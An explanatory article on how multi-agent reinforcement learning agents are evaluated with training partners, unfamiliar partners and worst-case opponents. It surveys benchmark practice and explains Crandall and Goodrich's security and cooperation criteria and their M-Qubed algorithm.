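# Testing multi-agent reinforcement learning agents with familiar, unfamiliar and worst-case partners and opponents

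## Three ways to test an agent that must act with others

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which two or more agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its applications include warehouse robots, board and video games, driving and automated trading. At each step, an agent observes some of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its payoff is its total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. The agent learns a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action based on what it has observed so far. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the payoff.

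When an agent acts alone, its policy has one expected payoff in a given environment, and evaluation amounts to estimating it. With several agents, the payoff also depends on the co-players (all other agents in the game, teammates or opponents), so the same policy can score well with some co-players and badly with others. Training also involves chance. A training run is one execution of a training algorithm from one random seed, the number that fixes the network's initial parameters and the course of its random exploration. The run yields a policy for each player, and a run from another seed may yield quite different ones. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, write that randomness in training and sensitivity to the other agents' behaviour complicate evaluation in the field.

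Interpreting any score therefore requires knowing who the co-players were. They can be the ones from training, unfamiliar ones, or the most harmful ones a tester can find, and scores can differ widely between these cases.

### Games and good play

Researchers describe these interactions with terms from game theory. In the simplest games, the players each make one choice at the same time, and a table gives their payoffs. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) sorts these games by how the players' payoffs relate. In a common-payoff game, everyone receives the same amount. For example, two players each choose A or B, and both receive 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs always add up to zero, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. Mixed-motive games lie in between, with interests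 that partly conflict. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players get −1 if they cooperate and −3 if they defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −5. The same categories apply to games with many steps, using expected payoffs over an episode instead of the entries in the table.

Four concepts describe good play in such games. Here $U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ is the expected payoff of player $i$ when it uses policy $\pi_i$ and the other players use $\pi_{-i}$.

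A best response is a policy that earns the most against given co-players:

$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

The best response to a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect, because defecting earns 0 and cooperating earns −1. There can be more than one best response. In rock-paper-scissors, every policy earns 0 on average against an opponent who picks each move with equal probability, so every policy is a best response.

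In a Nash equilibrium each player's policy is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing policy alone:

$$U_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) \le U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi'_i$$

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one equilibrium, mutual defection. The A/B game has three: both players choose A, both choose B, or both toss a fair coin. The first two give a reward of 10. Players who toss coins match half the time, so their average reward is 5. Knowing that agents have reached an equilibrium is therefore not enough to determine which one they reached or how much reward they get.

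An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other joint policy gives some player more without giving another player less. Mutual defection is not Pareto efficient, because mutual cooperation gives both players −1 instead of −3. In a common-payoff game, the efficient outcomes are those with the highest payoff.

The security value is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the others do:

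$$v_i = \max_{\pi_i} \min_{\pi_{-i}} U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

A player's security value is the highest payoff it can guarantee against any possible opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator may get −5 but a defector never gets less than −3, so the security value is −3. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a player who always makes the same throw risks −1 every time, but choosing uniformly at random guarantees an expected payoff of 0. Albrecht and colleagues call the security value the "maxmin value", and Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) call it the "minimax payoff" in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*

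Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives the first player the same value $v$, and equilibrium policies from separate training runs are interchangeable. The first player's policy secures at least $v$ and the second player's concedes at most $v$, so together they produce exactly $v$. Equilibrium policies are not interchangeable in the A/B game, because if one player follows the equilibrium in which both choose A and the other follows the one in which both choose B, the payoff is 0. A convention here is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if all players follow it.

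### The three evaluations

In a two-player game, training run $d$ produces the policies $\pi_1^d$ and $\pi_2^d$. Testing the first player's policy requires choosing a partner or opponent to play as the second player.

Ideal-case evaluation tests an agent only with the co-players it met in training. The resulting self-play score, $U_1(\pi_1^d, \pi_2^d)$, measures how well these particular agents do together.

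Cooperation evaluation tests how well an agent reaches mutually good outcomes with co-players it did not meet in training. The easiest version reuses existing policies. It pairs $\pi_1^d$ with $\pi_2^e$ from another run $e$, and the average over such pairs is the cross-play score. A more demanding version uses held-out co-players, which the researcher reserves for the test. These may be people or policies from other algorithms. A high payoff is enough to show success in a common-payoff game, but in a mixed-motive game the researcher must check both players' payoffs, because an agent can do well for itself by exploiting a stranger who cooperates. The test does not apply to two-player zero-sum games, where no outcome is better for both players than another.

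Worst-case evaluation tests how low the most damaging co-player in a stated class can drive the agent's payoff. For a class $C$ of co-players the result is

$$\min_{\sigma \in C} U_1(\pi_1^d, \sigma)$$

A worst-case result holds only for the class $C$ of opponents tested. If $C$ contains every possible policy, no agent can score above its security value, and the shortfall from that value measures how much more the agent could have guaranteed. If $C$ contains five opponents the researcher happened to have, a good score is weak evidence of how the agent would do against a sixth. In two-player zero-sum games, researchers usually report exploitability, which is how much more a best-responding opponent gains against the policy than it would against optimal play. A player who always throws rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always throws paper wins 1 every round and would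 average 0 against optimal play.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put self-play and cross-play scores in one table. They trained the same algorithm several times, changing only the seed. Each row is the first player's training run and each column is the second player's, so self-play scores lie on the diagonal and cross-play scores off it. In their games, the average drop from self-play to cross-play ranged from almost nothing to 71.7%.

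The meanings of "self-play" and "cross-play" vary between papers. Albrecht and colleagues distinguish two uses of "self-play", one in which all agents run the same learning algorithm and one in which a single policy trains directly against itself. Both describe training, whereas the self-play score is a payoff in a test. For "cross-play", *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) pairs agents trained by the same algorithm from different seeds, a setting the field calls zero-shot coordination. The cross-play scores in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) come from pairing different algorithms. An agent could plausibly pass the test with other seeds and fail it with other algorithms, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

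### Frozen policies and learners

Each of the three evaluations also requires choosing whether the agents keep learning during the test. A frozen policy is a trained policy that no longer updates. A learner adapts while it plays, so its test score includes whatever it loses before it has adapted.

A frozen agent can still respond to what others do. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, Tit-for-Tat repeats its co-player's previous move, so its actions can change every round even though its rule is fixed. The boundary between frozen and learning agents is a little blurry, and Shoham and colleagues remark that most strategies in repeated games embody a learning rule of some sort. The line is easier to draw for trained neural networks, which are frozen once their parameters stop changing.

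The older literature mostly tests learning procedures. A typical example is fictitious play, which dates from 1951. An agent counts how often its co-player has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the co-player's policy, and plays a best response. In that literature, "self-play" means that every agent uses the same learning procedure, and the formal criteria for success are requirements on that procedure. In deep reinforcement learning, researchers mostly train agents first, then freeze their policies and measure how they perform. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes the zero-shot setting as one in which agents have no time to update their policies once they meet their partners.

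The difference can reverse a verdict about which behaviour is better. Shoham and colleagues give a game in which one player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right, with these payoffs (the Up/Down player's first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Against a frozen co-player, Down always gets the first player exactly 1 more than Up: 2 instead of 1 if the co-player is stuck on Left, and 4 instead of 3 if it is stuck on Right. Against a co-player that learns, always choosing Up is better. The co-player responds to Up by moving to Right, which gives the first player 3 per round. It responds to Down by moving to Left, where its own reward is higher, and the first player gets only 2. A test against frozen co-players would therefore rank the two policies in the wrong order for an agent expected to meet learners. The paper concludes that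 in a multi-agent setting one cannot separate learning from teaching.

The meaning of a self-play result also depends on whether the agents are still learning. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) ran learning algorithms in many pairings and found that most of them, though not Q-learning, earned less on average in self-play than with other algorithms. In deep learning papers, the self-play score tends to be the higher one, but it measures the payoff of two finished policies that were trained together. The 2014 paper measured copies of one algorithm adapting to each other during play.

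### The matching game, worked through

The A/B game is small enough to work out by hand. Each player gets 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. We assume that each training run settles on A or B with equal probability and that the policies are frozen.

Both players from a run have settled on the same letter, so every run has a self-play score of 1. Two independent runs have four equally likely combinations, AA, AB, BA and BB, so the average cross-play score is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Each pair of runs scores either 1 or 0, so a researcher who trains only two runs will see either perfect coordination or none.

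The worst co-player for a policy that has settled on A is one that always plays B, which reduces the payoff to 0. This co-player need not be hostile, since it could be a policy from another training run that scores perfectly in self-play.

To find the security value, suppose a player chooses A with probability $p$. It earns $p$ against a co-player who always plays A and $1-p$ against one who always plays B, so it can guarantee only the smaller of the two. This guarantee is highest at $p = 0.5$, so the security value is 0.5. The table compares the trained policy with this coin-tossing policy.

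| | Settled on A or on B | Equal randomising |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play score | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cross-play score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Payoff with the worst co-player | 0 | 0.5 |

The settled policy scores twice as high as the other policy in self-play, the same in cross-play, and lower in the worst case.

Could one have worked out the other numbers from the self-play score? Changing the example a little shows that one could not. Let a mismatch pay $c$ instead of 0, with $c$ anywhere from 0 up to 1, and let training settle on A with probability $r$ instead of one half. The self-play score remains 1 throughout. The other three numbers become:

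- cross-play score: $1 - 2r(1-r)(1-c)$
- payoff with the worst co-player: $c$
- security value: $(1+c)/2$

With $c = 0$ and $r = 0.5$, these are the 0.5, 0 and 0.5 given earlier. With $c = 0.9$, they are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.95, so even the worst partner does little harm. With $c = 0$ and $r = 1$, which might happen if the code happened to break every tie in favour of A, the cross-play score is 1 but the worst case is still 0. An agent that scores 1 in self-play can therefore have nearly any value for the other scores, and a good cross-play score does not rule out a bad worst case.

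More conventions make matters worse. Suppose there are $K$ options, only a match pays, and each run settles on one of the $K$ with equal chance. Two runs both settle on a given option with probability $1/K^2$, and there are $K$ options to match on, so the expected cross-play score is

$$K \cdot \frac{1}{K^2} = \frac{1}{K}$$

The self-play score is 1 for every $K$. Hu and colleagues use ten identical levers, so two strangers who each pull a lever at random match with probability 0.1. When they trained self-play agents on a version of this game, the agents scored 1.0 in training but failed entirely to coordinate with agents from other runs.

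In that version, one of the ten levers gives a reward of only 0.9. Ordinary self-play training avoids it because the other nine give 1. But those nine are indistinguishable, so two strangers who each pick one of them at random match one time in nine and average about 0.11. If both choose the 0.9 lever instead, they get 0.9 every time. Choosing that lever doesn't improve the worst case, because a co-player who pulls any other lever still reduces the reward to 0.

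All these figures assume frozen policies. In the original two-option game, a fictitious-play learner paired with a policy frozen on A chooses randomly in the first round, then always plays A because it has seen its partner play A. The pair therefore averages 0.995 over 100 rounds. Two such learners together may do far worse. If they start on different letters and each breaks ties by repeating its last action, they never match, because each responds to the other's past choices and both switch letters at the same time.

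## What deep reinforcement learning papers usually test, and why

Readers usually have to work out from the experimental setup which of the three evaluations a deep multi-agent paper uses. For each of the other agents in the test, they need to know what controlled it, whether it came from the same training run as the tested agent, whether it followed a script, and whether it had any incentive to do harm.

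*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compared nine training algorithms on 25 tasks that include most of the usual arrangements of partners and opponents. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), teammates from a single training run fight an enemy team in a video game. The enemies follow fixed policies, and the learned team has fought them throughout its training. In Predator-Prey, one of the Multi-Agent Particle Environments (MPE), a learned team chases a prey in a two-dimensional space. Papoudakis and colleagues trained the prey in advance and then froze its policy. In their Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), robots fetch shelves and have no opponents.

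All of these are ideal-case tests. The prey can be confusing because its policy comes from a different training run, but the predators trained against that same prey, so it is a familiar opponent. The prey learned to escape from other predators, and a prey trained against the team under test might well escape more often.

The phrase "averaged over five seeds" is also easy to misread. It means the researchers trained five separate teams and tested each one on its own, without mixing agents from different teams.

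A test against a hostile co-player is not always a worst-case test either. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) reports that several defences did well against the adversaries they had trained with but failed against worst-case adversaries at test time. The suggested explanation for one of these failures is that the defence's training adversaries were too weak. A reader should therefore check whether the researchers searched for a harmful co-player after freezing the policy or reused one from training.

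### The standard protocol

Papoudakis and colleagues follow a typical procedure for cooperative benchmarks. They pause training at 41 evenly spaced points, and at each point the team plays 100 test episodes with its current policies. They record the average return, which is the total reward per episode, and repeat the whole process with five seeds. In most tasks, algorithms that can reuse old experience train for 2 or 4 million time steps, and the others train for ten times as long.

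This gives two results for each algorithm and task. The maximum return is the average over the five seeds at the point in training where that average is highest. The average return is taken over all the test points, so it also reflects how fast the algorithm learns.

Both results are self-play scores. In many of the experiments, the agents even share parameters, meaning that one network controls the whole team and receives each agent's identity as an extra input. Papoudakis and colleagues also used self-play to decide which version of each algorithm to test, choosing settings such as the learning rate by comparing maximum returns.

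One of their own tasks shows how much this can hide. In the penalty game, two players each choose one of three actions, 25 times in a row, and both receive the payoff in the table. Papoudakis and colleagues tried several sizes of penalty, and this is the harshest:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | −100 |

Suppose that in one training run the row player settles on A and the column player on C, while in another the row player settles on C and the column player on A. Both runs score 10 per step in self-play, the best possible. But if the row player from the first run meets the column player from the second, both choose A and they get −100 per step. In the opposite pairing, both choose C and also get −100. The players receive the same observation at every step, so they can't detect the problem from what they observe. The protocol does not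 include such pairings, so a table of maximum returns would show the best possible score for both runs.

In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) used this setup to test 11 algorithms on a wider range of tasks. They ran 100 test episodes every 50,000 steps, and their main score is the mean return, over five seeds, of the best policy from late in training.

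They do criticise existing practice, but on different grounds. They object that researchers mostly evaluate cooperative algorithms on SMAC and Google Research Football, where a learned team plays against bots with fixed policies. They think these games reward countering opponents and neglect coordination within the team. They instead use harder tasks without opponents, on which several algorithms that had led on the older benchmarks did worse than standard ones. This is evidence of overfitting to tasks, but it doesn't show whether the agents have also overfitted to each other, because the teammates still come from the same training run.

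The gap is clearest in their use of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and have to deliver soups quickly. Its designers developed it to study coordination between people and AI, but Papadopoulos and colleagues trained and tested both cooks together. The best algorithm averaged 487.8 on one kitchen layout. That is a strong result for cooks who have only worked with each other, but it doesn't measure how well either would work with a person.

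### How strong is the evidence of neglect?

Two meta-analyses examine evaluation in this field. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperative deep multi-agent learning, published from 2016 to 2022, in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*. For each paper, they recorded the algorithms, the environments and tasks, the performance measures, the number of runs and test episodes, and whether the results came from earlier work. Their list of annotations does not include who the test co-players were.

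A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty. SMAC appeared in 37 of the papers and MPE in 33, and many papers used only one environment. Reported scores for QMIX, the most popular algorithm in the dataset, differed widely between papers. In a closer comparison on one SMAC map, the differences remained even after accounting for the game version, the length of training and the other details that the papers gave.

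They also showed that the choice of test conditions can easily change a conclusion. The creators of SMAC compared four algorithms on 14 maps and found QMIX to be the best. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the data from only six of those maps, a typical number for papers in the field. QMIX no longer performed better than VDN, an older algorithm, and VDN appeared to learn from less data. The choice of co-players could plausibly change rankings in the same way, but we can't tell from their data whether it does.

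Gorsane and colleagues come close to the question of unfamiliar co-players when they note that researchers commonly test agents on the exact map they trained on, under the same conditions, and recommend more testing on unseen tasks. Their proposed protocol still scores "the best joint policy found during training", with 320 test episodes and ten training runs, so researchers who follow it will still measure self-play. They acknowledge that they cover only cooperative settings, and point to other work on protocols for competitive and mixed-motive games.

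Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, extended the dataset with 29 papers from April to December 2022, collected to the same standards. Most of the problems remained. The share of papers that reported their evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022, and SMAC was still the most popular environment. They also note that SMAC's creators found that agents can solve the original version by memorising what to do at each time step, because the game is deterministic. Such an agent could ignore its teammates and still get an excellent score, as long as they do the same thing every time.

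Neither analysis reports how many papers tested agents with unseen co-players, so the widely stated claim that researchers neglect such tests has no published count to support it. Somebody could produce the count by rereading the papers and adding a column to the two studies' public data.

Several papers support this judgement. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) criticises researchers' tendency to test agents in the environment where they trained, and says that multi-agent training adds the problem of unseen partners and opponents. *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats overfitting to training partners as a known problem. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues argue in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a 2021 working draft, that the lack of cross-play evaluation obscures a fundamental problem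 in mixed-motive games. Li and Wellman write that relatively few works consider how to evaluate deep multi-agent learning, and that researchers typically test agents against a selected set of background opponents.

Most of these authors were proposing a new test or training method, so they had some incentive to describe the gap as large. The complaint also has exceptions, starting with the 2017 experiments of Lanctot and colleagues on teamwork and of Lerer and Peysakhovich on social dilemmas. It does not fit two-player zero-sum games very well, because distance from equilibrium is an accepted measure there.

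The 2025 benchmark by Papadopoulos and colleagues suggests that the standard protocol has changed little, but *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes pairing a trained policy with unseen agents as a recognised way to evaluate generalisation, and cites several examples. The cross-play experiments from 2024 and 2025 in the previous section also support this. So researchers who study unfamiliar partners seem to test with them, while the mainstream benchmarks leave them out. Even these specialists may have paid less attention to worst-case performance, since the minimax paper criticises existing methods for ad hoc teamwork (cooperation without prior coordination) for offering only limited guarantees about it.

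Stastny and colleagues nearly draw the three-way contrast. They compare self-play with cross-play payoffs, and when discussing possible solutions, they describe a tradeoff between robustness to independently trained policies and exploitability. But they call an agent exploitable if it gives way when its co-player insists on the outcome the co-player prefers, and they do not search for the co-player that would do the most damage.

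### Why researchers stop at self-play

The most basic reason is probably that one research group controls every learning agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues define the goal as finding the joint policy, meaning a policy for each agent, that earns the highest shared reward. The self-play score measures what researchers with that goal are trying to maximise, so they have no obvious reason to test agents without the teammates they trained with. Gorsane and colleagues add that when agents share a goal and a reward, sensible evaluation methods from single-agent learning often carry over directly. Those methods don't involve co-players, so a researcher who borrows them may never think to vary the co-players. Neither paper gives this as an explanation for the missing tests. It is an inference, but I expect few researchers would dispute it.

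Convenience probably matters as well. SMAC comes with built-in opponents and a software package that runs the standard algorithms on it. A researcher who uses both gets scores that readers can compare with those in earlier papers. To test with new partners or opponents, the researcher would have to build them and then rerun every older algorithm with them. Gorsane and colleagues mention the software and the variety of maps among SMAC's attractions, but the link between convenience and the missing tests is again an inference.

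*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) states that there are few adequate benchmarks for testing agents with people or with agents based on human data, because such partners are cumbersome to obtain. Even with plenty of co-players, researchers would have to agree on how much weight to give each one. Li and Wellman consider it questionable to weight all co-players in a pool equally, since some are more relevant than others.

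Two careful researchers could rank the same agents differently because they tested them with different mixes of partners. Suppose one agent earns 10 with cautious partners and 0 with bold ones, while another earns 6 with both. If half the partners are cautious, the first agent averages 5 and ranks below the second. If 80% are cautious, the first agent averages 8 and ranks above the second.

Cross-play between seeds uses co-players that already exist, so this difficulty does not explain why it is missing. Five runs of a two-player task give 5 × 4 = 20 mixed pairings. Testing each pairing for 100 episodes would take 2,000 episodes and no further training, whereas Papoudakis and colleagues' protocol already requires 20,500 test episodes for most tasks. Habit seems the most likely explanation.

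The computation required is a better excuse for omitting worst-case tests. The most damaging co-player for one policy may be harmless to another, so each policy needs its own search, usually done by training an adversary. Training nine algorithms on 25 tasks with five seeds each produces 1,125 teams, and each team would need at least one such search. Gorsane and colleagues observe that computing demands already lead most researchers to settle for few training runs. The same demands probably discourage researchers from training adversaries as well, although Gorsane and colleagues do not say so.

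Researchers also lack an agreed standard of success for mixed-motive games. Stastny and colleagues use a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky in which two players get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. A tester who adds the payoffs will prefer Bach, which gives a total of 5 instead of 4. One who looks at the worse-off player will prefer Stravinsky. One who multiplies the payoffs will prefer that the players alternate between the two outcomes, because their average payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, and the product is 4.5 instead of the 4 they would get by always choosing Bach or always choosing Stravinsky.

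Each of these rules has attractive properties, but Stastny and colleagues point out that no single rule has all of them. They also explain that researchers can easily overlook the issue because the mixed-motive games usually studied have one cooperative outcome that everyone can accept. The lack of a standard may discourage testing, though this is an inference, and it is not a reason to skip testing altogether. A pair that ends up with nothing has failed by all three rules, so a researcher can detect that failure by reporting both payoffs, without choosing a rule.

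### When testing the training team is enough

Ideal-case evaluation is sometimes the right test. Suppose a firm trains a team of warehouse robots in an accurate simulator and installs it in a building with no other robots or people. The self-play score then estimates how well the team will perform there. A team from another seed might have learned to pass on the left instead of the right, but it will never enter the building, so failing to coordinate with it doesn't matter. The firm can train ten teams and install the best. Gorsane and colleagues defend their own measure on similar grounds, noting that practitioners typically save the best-performing policy as the final model.

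Choosing agents by one of the other tests could make the firm worse off. In the matching game from the previous section, a firm that picked the coin-tossing pair for its better worst case would halve its payoff to protect against a co-player it will never meet.

Self-play is also a sensible first test. On the hardest Overcooked layout that Papadopoulos and colleagues used, no algorithm averaged more than 0.13. There is little point in testing those agents with unfamiliar partners when they can hardly deliver a soup with familiar ones.

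The argument depends on the team staying as it was in training. A replacement robot with a copy of the old policy is fine, but a robot with a newly trained policy may follow a different convention. A fleet of ten robots has 45 pairs. Updating one robot creates 9 mixed pairs, and updating five creates 25, which is more than half. If the two versions are incompatible, a gradual rollout therefore causes the most disruption halfway through. If the firm knows about the incompatibility, it can avoid this by updating all the robots at once.

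Faults are harder to schedule. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (2022) describes a task in which two agents have to press buttons. A team trained with QMIX and a team trained with crashes both completed it under normal conditions. When one agent crashed, the remaining QMIX agent pressed the nearest button and then wandered. It could not observe that its partner had crashed, and it never tried the other button. The team trained with crashes still finished the task. This is a toy example, but the two teams looked equally capable when no agent crashed.

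A crashed partner is also a fairly mild case, because a robot that stops in a corner does less damage than one that keeps blocking the main aisle. An attacker who gained control of a robot could look for the behaviour that disrupts the others most. The argument for ideal-case testing hardly applies to driving or automated trading, where other people's vehicles and trading programs are present from the first day.

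## The two requirements of Crandall and Goodrich (2005)

*Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2005) proposes a standard of success for learners that applies whoever their co-players are. It covers repeated matrix games, in which the same players face the same payoff table every round. A learner must average at least its security value, which is the highest average payoff it can guarantee whatever the others do, and must reach mutually profitable arrangements with co-players who are open to them. These requirements roughly match worst-case and cooperation evaluation, but they apply to learners rather than frozen policies.

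In the setting of Crandall and Goodrich (2005), each player sees everyone's actions and its own payoffs, but not the others' payoffs. It can calculate its own security value, but can't tell from its payoffs whether it is facing a partner or a rival.

### Why a one-shot equilibrium is a poor goal

Most earlier learners aimed for a best response to their co-players, which was also part of the criterion Bowling and Veloso proposed in 2002. Two such learners often end up in a one-shot equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium of a single round). In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Crandall and Goodrich use, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The one-shot equilibrium is mutual defection, so both players get 1.

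Repetition makes better outcomes possible. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 per round. If each round counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which holds whenever $\gamma$ is at least 0.5. Permanent cooperation is then an equilibrium of the repeated game, although it is not one of the single round.

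The folk theorem generalises this example. For any pair of average payoffs that the players can produce by mixing the outcomes in the table, some equilibrium of the repeated game sustains those payoffs, as long as each player gets at least its security value and both care enough about the future. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, the possibilities include 3 each, 2.5 each from taking turns to defect, and 4 for one player with 1.5 for the other.

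Shapley's game shows the gain from taking turns. It is Rock-Paper-Scissors, except that the loser gets 0 instead of −1:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Paper | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Scissors | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the one-shot equilibrium, both players choose at random. Each player wins in three of the nine cells, so each averages 1/3. If they take turns winning, they never land on a cell that pays nothing to both, and each averages 1/2.

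Many repeated games have infinitely many equilibria, and the folk theorem doesn't identify which one to aim for. Crandall and Goodrich add that a learner can hardly tell whether it is playing its part in an equilibrium while the other players are still learning. They therefore set minimum requirements for a learner's eventual payoffs.

### Security, and compromise or cooperation

The security property requires that an agent not learn strategies whose expected average payoff is below its security value (which Crandall and Goodrich call the "minimax value"). An agent can satisfy this trivially by always playing its security strategy, the policy that guarantees the security value, but it may miss higher payoffs. In their version of the Stag Hunt, two players get 4 each if both take the risky action and 2 each if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets −5 and the other gets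 3. Always playing safe guarantees at least 2 but gives up any chance of 4.

The compromise/cooperate property therefore adds two demands:

- Influence: if some sequence of actions would bring the co-players to behave in a way that lets the agent earn more than its security value from then on, the agent should play such a sequence and then take advantage of the result.
- Compromise: in any game that is not purely competitive, co-players must be able to influence the agent in the same way.

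An agent that can influence others but never gives way would do badly against a copy of itself. In the game of Chicken, if one player stands firm and the other yields, the firm player gets 3.5 and the other gets 2. If both yield, they get 3 each, but if both stand firm, they get only 1 each.

No agent can meet the influence requirement with every possible co-player. One co-player might cooperate forever if the agent's first move is to cooperate and defect forever otherwise, while another does the reverse, so no opening move gets both to cooperate. In his doctoral dissertation, *Learning Successful Strategies in Repeated General-Sum Games*, Crandall (2005) accepts this limit and examines the requirement mainly in self-play between learners.

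Crandall also acknowledges that the property requires only that an agent earn more than its security value, so an average of 1.01 in the Prisoner's Dilemma would satisfy it, even though mutual cooperation yields 3. He calls such a low threshold "hardly useful" and suggests treating the property as a matter of degree. The low threshold is a serious weakness if the property is used as a pass-or-fail test.

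### Eight existing learners

Crandall and Goodrich classified eight well-known learning algorithms by whether they had each property. For compromise and cooperation, they considered only self-play:

| Learner | Security | Compromise/cooperate in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No |
| Fictitious play | No | No |
| Minimax-Q | Yes | No |
| Nash-Q | No | No |
| Friend-or-Foe Q (FFQ) | Yes | In cooperative games |
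| WoLF-PHC | No | No |
| Satisficing learning | No | In most non-competitive games |
| GIGA-WoLF | Yes | No |

Minimax-Q is secure, but it plays as if its co-player will do the most damage possible, so it never takes the risks that cooperation requires. A satisficing learner repeats an action as long as the payoff meets its aspiration level, which drops when payoffs are lower. Pairs of such learners often reach a compromise, but their aspiration levels can fall below the security value, so they aren't secure. FFQ comes closest to having both properties, but it must be told in advance what kind of game it is playing.

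The verdicts apply to matrix games as a whole, so a learner marked "No" may still cooperate sometimes. In Crandall's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, one version of Q-learning had the same median payoff in self-play as Crandall and Goodrich's algorithm, although its results varied much more.

Crandall also narrows the claim that no known algorithm had both properties. He limits it to learners that do not know their co-players' payoffs, since Powers and Shoham had published an algorithm that met similar criteria but needed the full payoff table.

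### How M-Qubed works

Crandall and Goodrich designed an algorithm, M-Qubed (Max or Minimax Q-learning), to have both properties. Q-learning estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each state of the environment. These estimates are called Q-values. A matrix game has no states of its own, so M-Qubed uses the players' previous actions as states. The Prisoner's Dilemma then has four states, one for each combination of actions in the last round.

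Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives payoff $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. It updates its estimate as follows:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \sum_b \pi(s',b)\,Q(s',b)\Big)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each new experience moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the new target, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95. The sum is the agent's estimate of the value of the next state. It is an average of the Q-values there, weighted by $\pi(s',b)$, the probability that the agent will choose action $b$. Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest Q-value in the next state instead. M-Qubed sometimes randomises, so the average is a more accurate forecast of its future reward.

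Next, the agent uses two rules to decide whether to act predictably or play its security strategy, which in competitive games is often random. The Q-value rule compares the highest Q-value in the current state with $m/(1-\gamma)$, the value of earning the security value $m$ forever. If the Q-value is higher, the agent takes the corresponding action, and otherwise it plays its security strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20, and permanent cooperation is worth 3/0.05 = 60. This rule lets the agent pursue promising arrangements, but Q-values can be out of date when a co-player changes its behaviour, which an opponent could exploit.

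Under the average-payoff rule, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value if its average payoff so far exceeds $m$, and otherwise plays the security strategy. This is safer but slow. After a bad start, the agent may keep playing the security strategy even when a better option has become available.

M-Qubed learns how to mix the two. It uses the average-payoff rule with probability $\beta$, which it calculates from a running score $\beta'$. The score starts at 0 and changes after every round:

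$$\beta' \leftarrow \begin{cases} \beta' + \lambda(r-m) & \text{after using the average-payoff rule} \\ \beta' - \lambda(r-m) & \text{after using the Q-value rule} \end{cases}$$

The probability $\beta$ is the score $\beta'$ limited to the range 0 to 1. The agent therefore starts by using only the Q-value rule and becomes more cautious as that rule earns less than $m$. In Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins 1 if two coins match and the other wins 1 if they differ, the paper's settings give $\lambda = 0.0005$. An opponent could therefore win about 2,000 points from the Q-value rule before $\beta$ reached 1.

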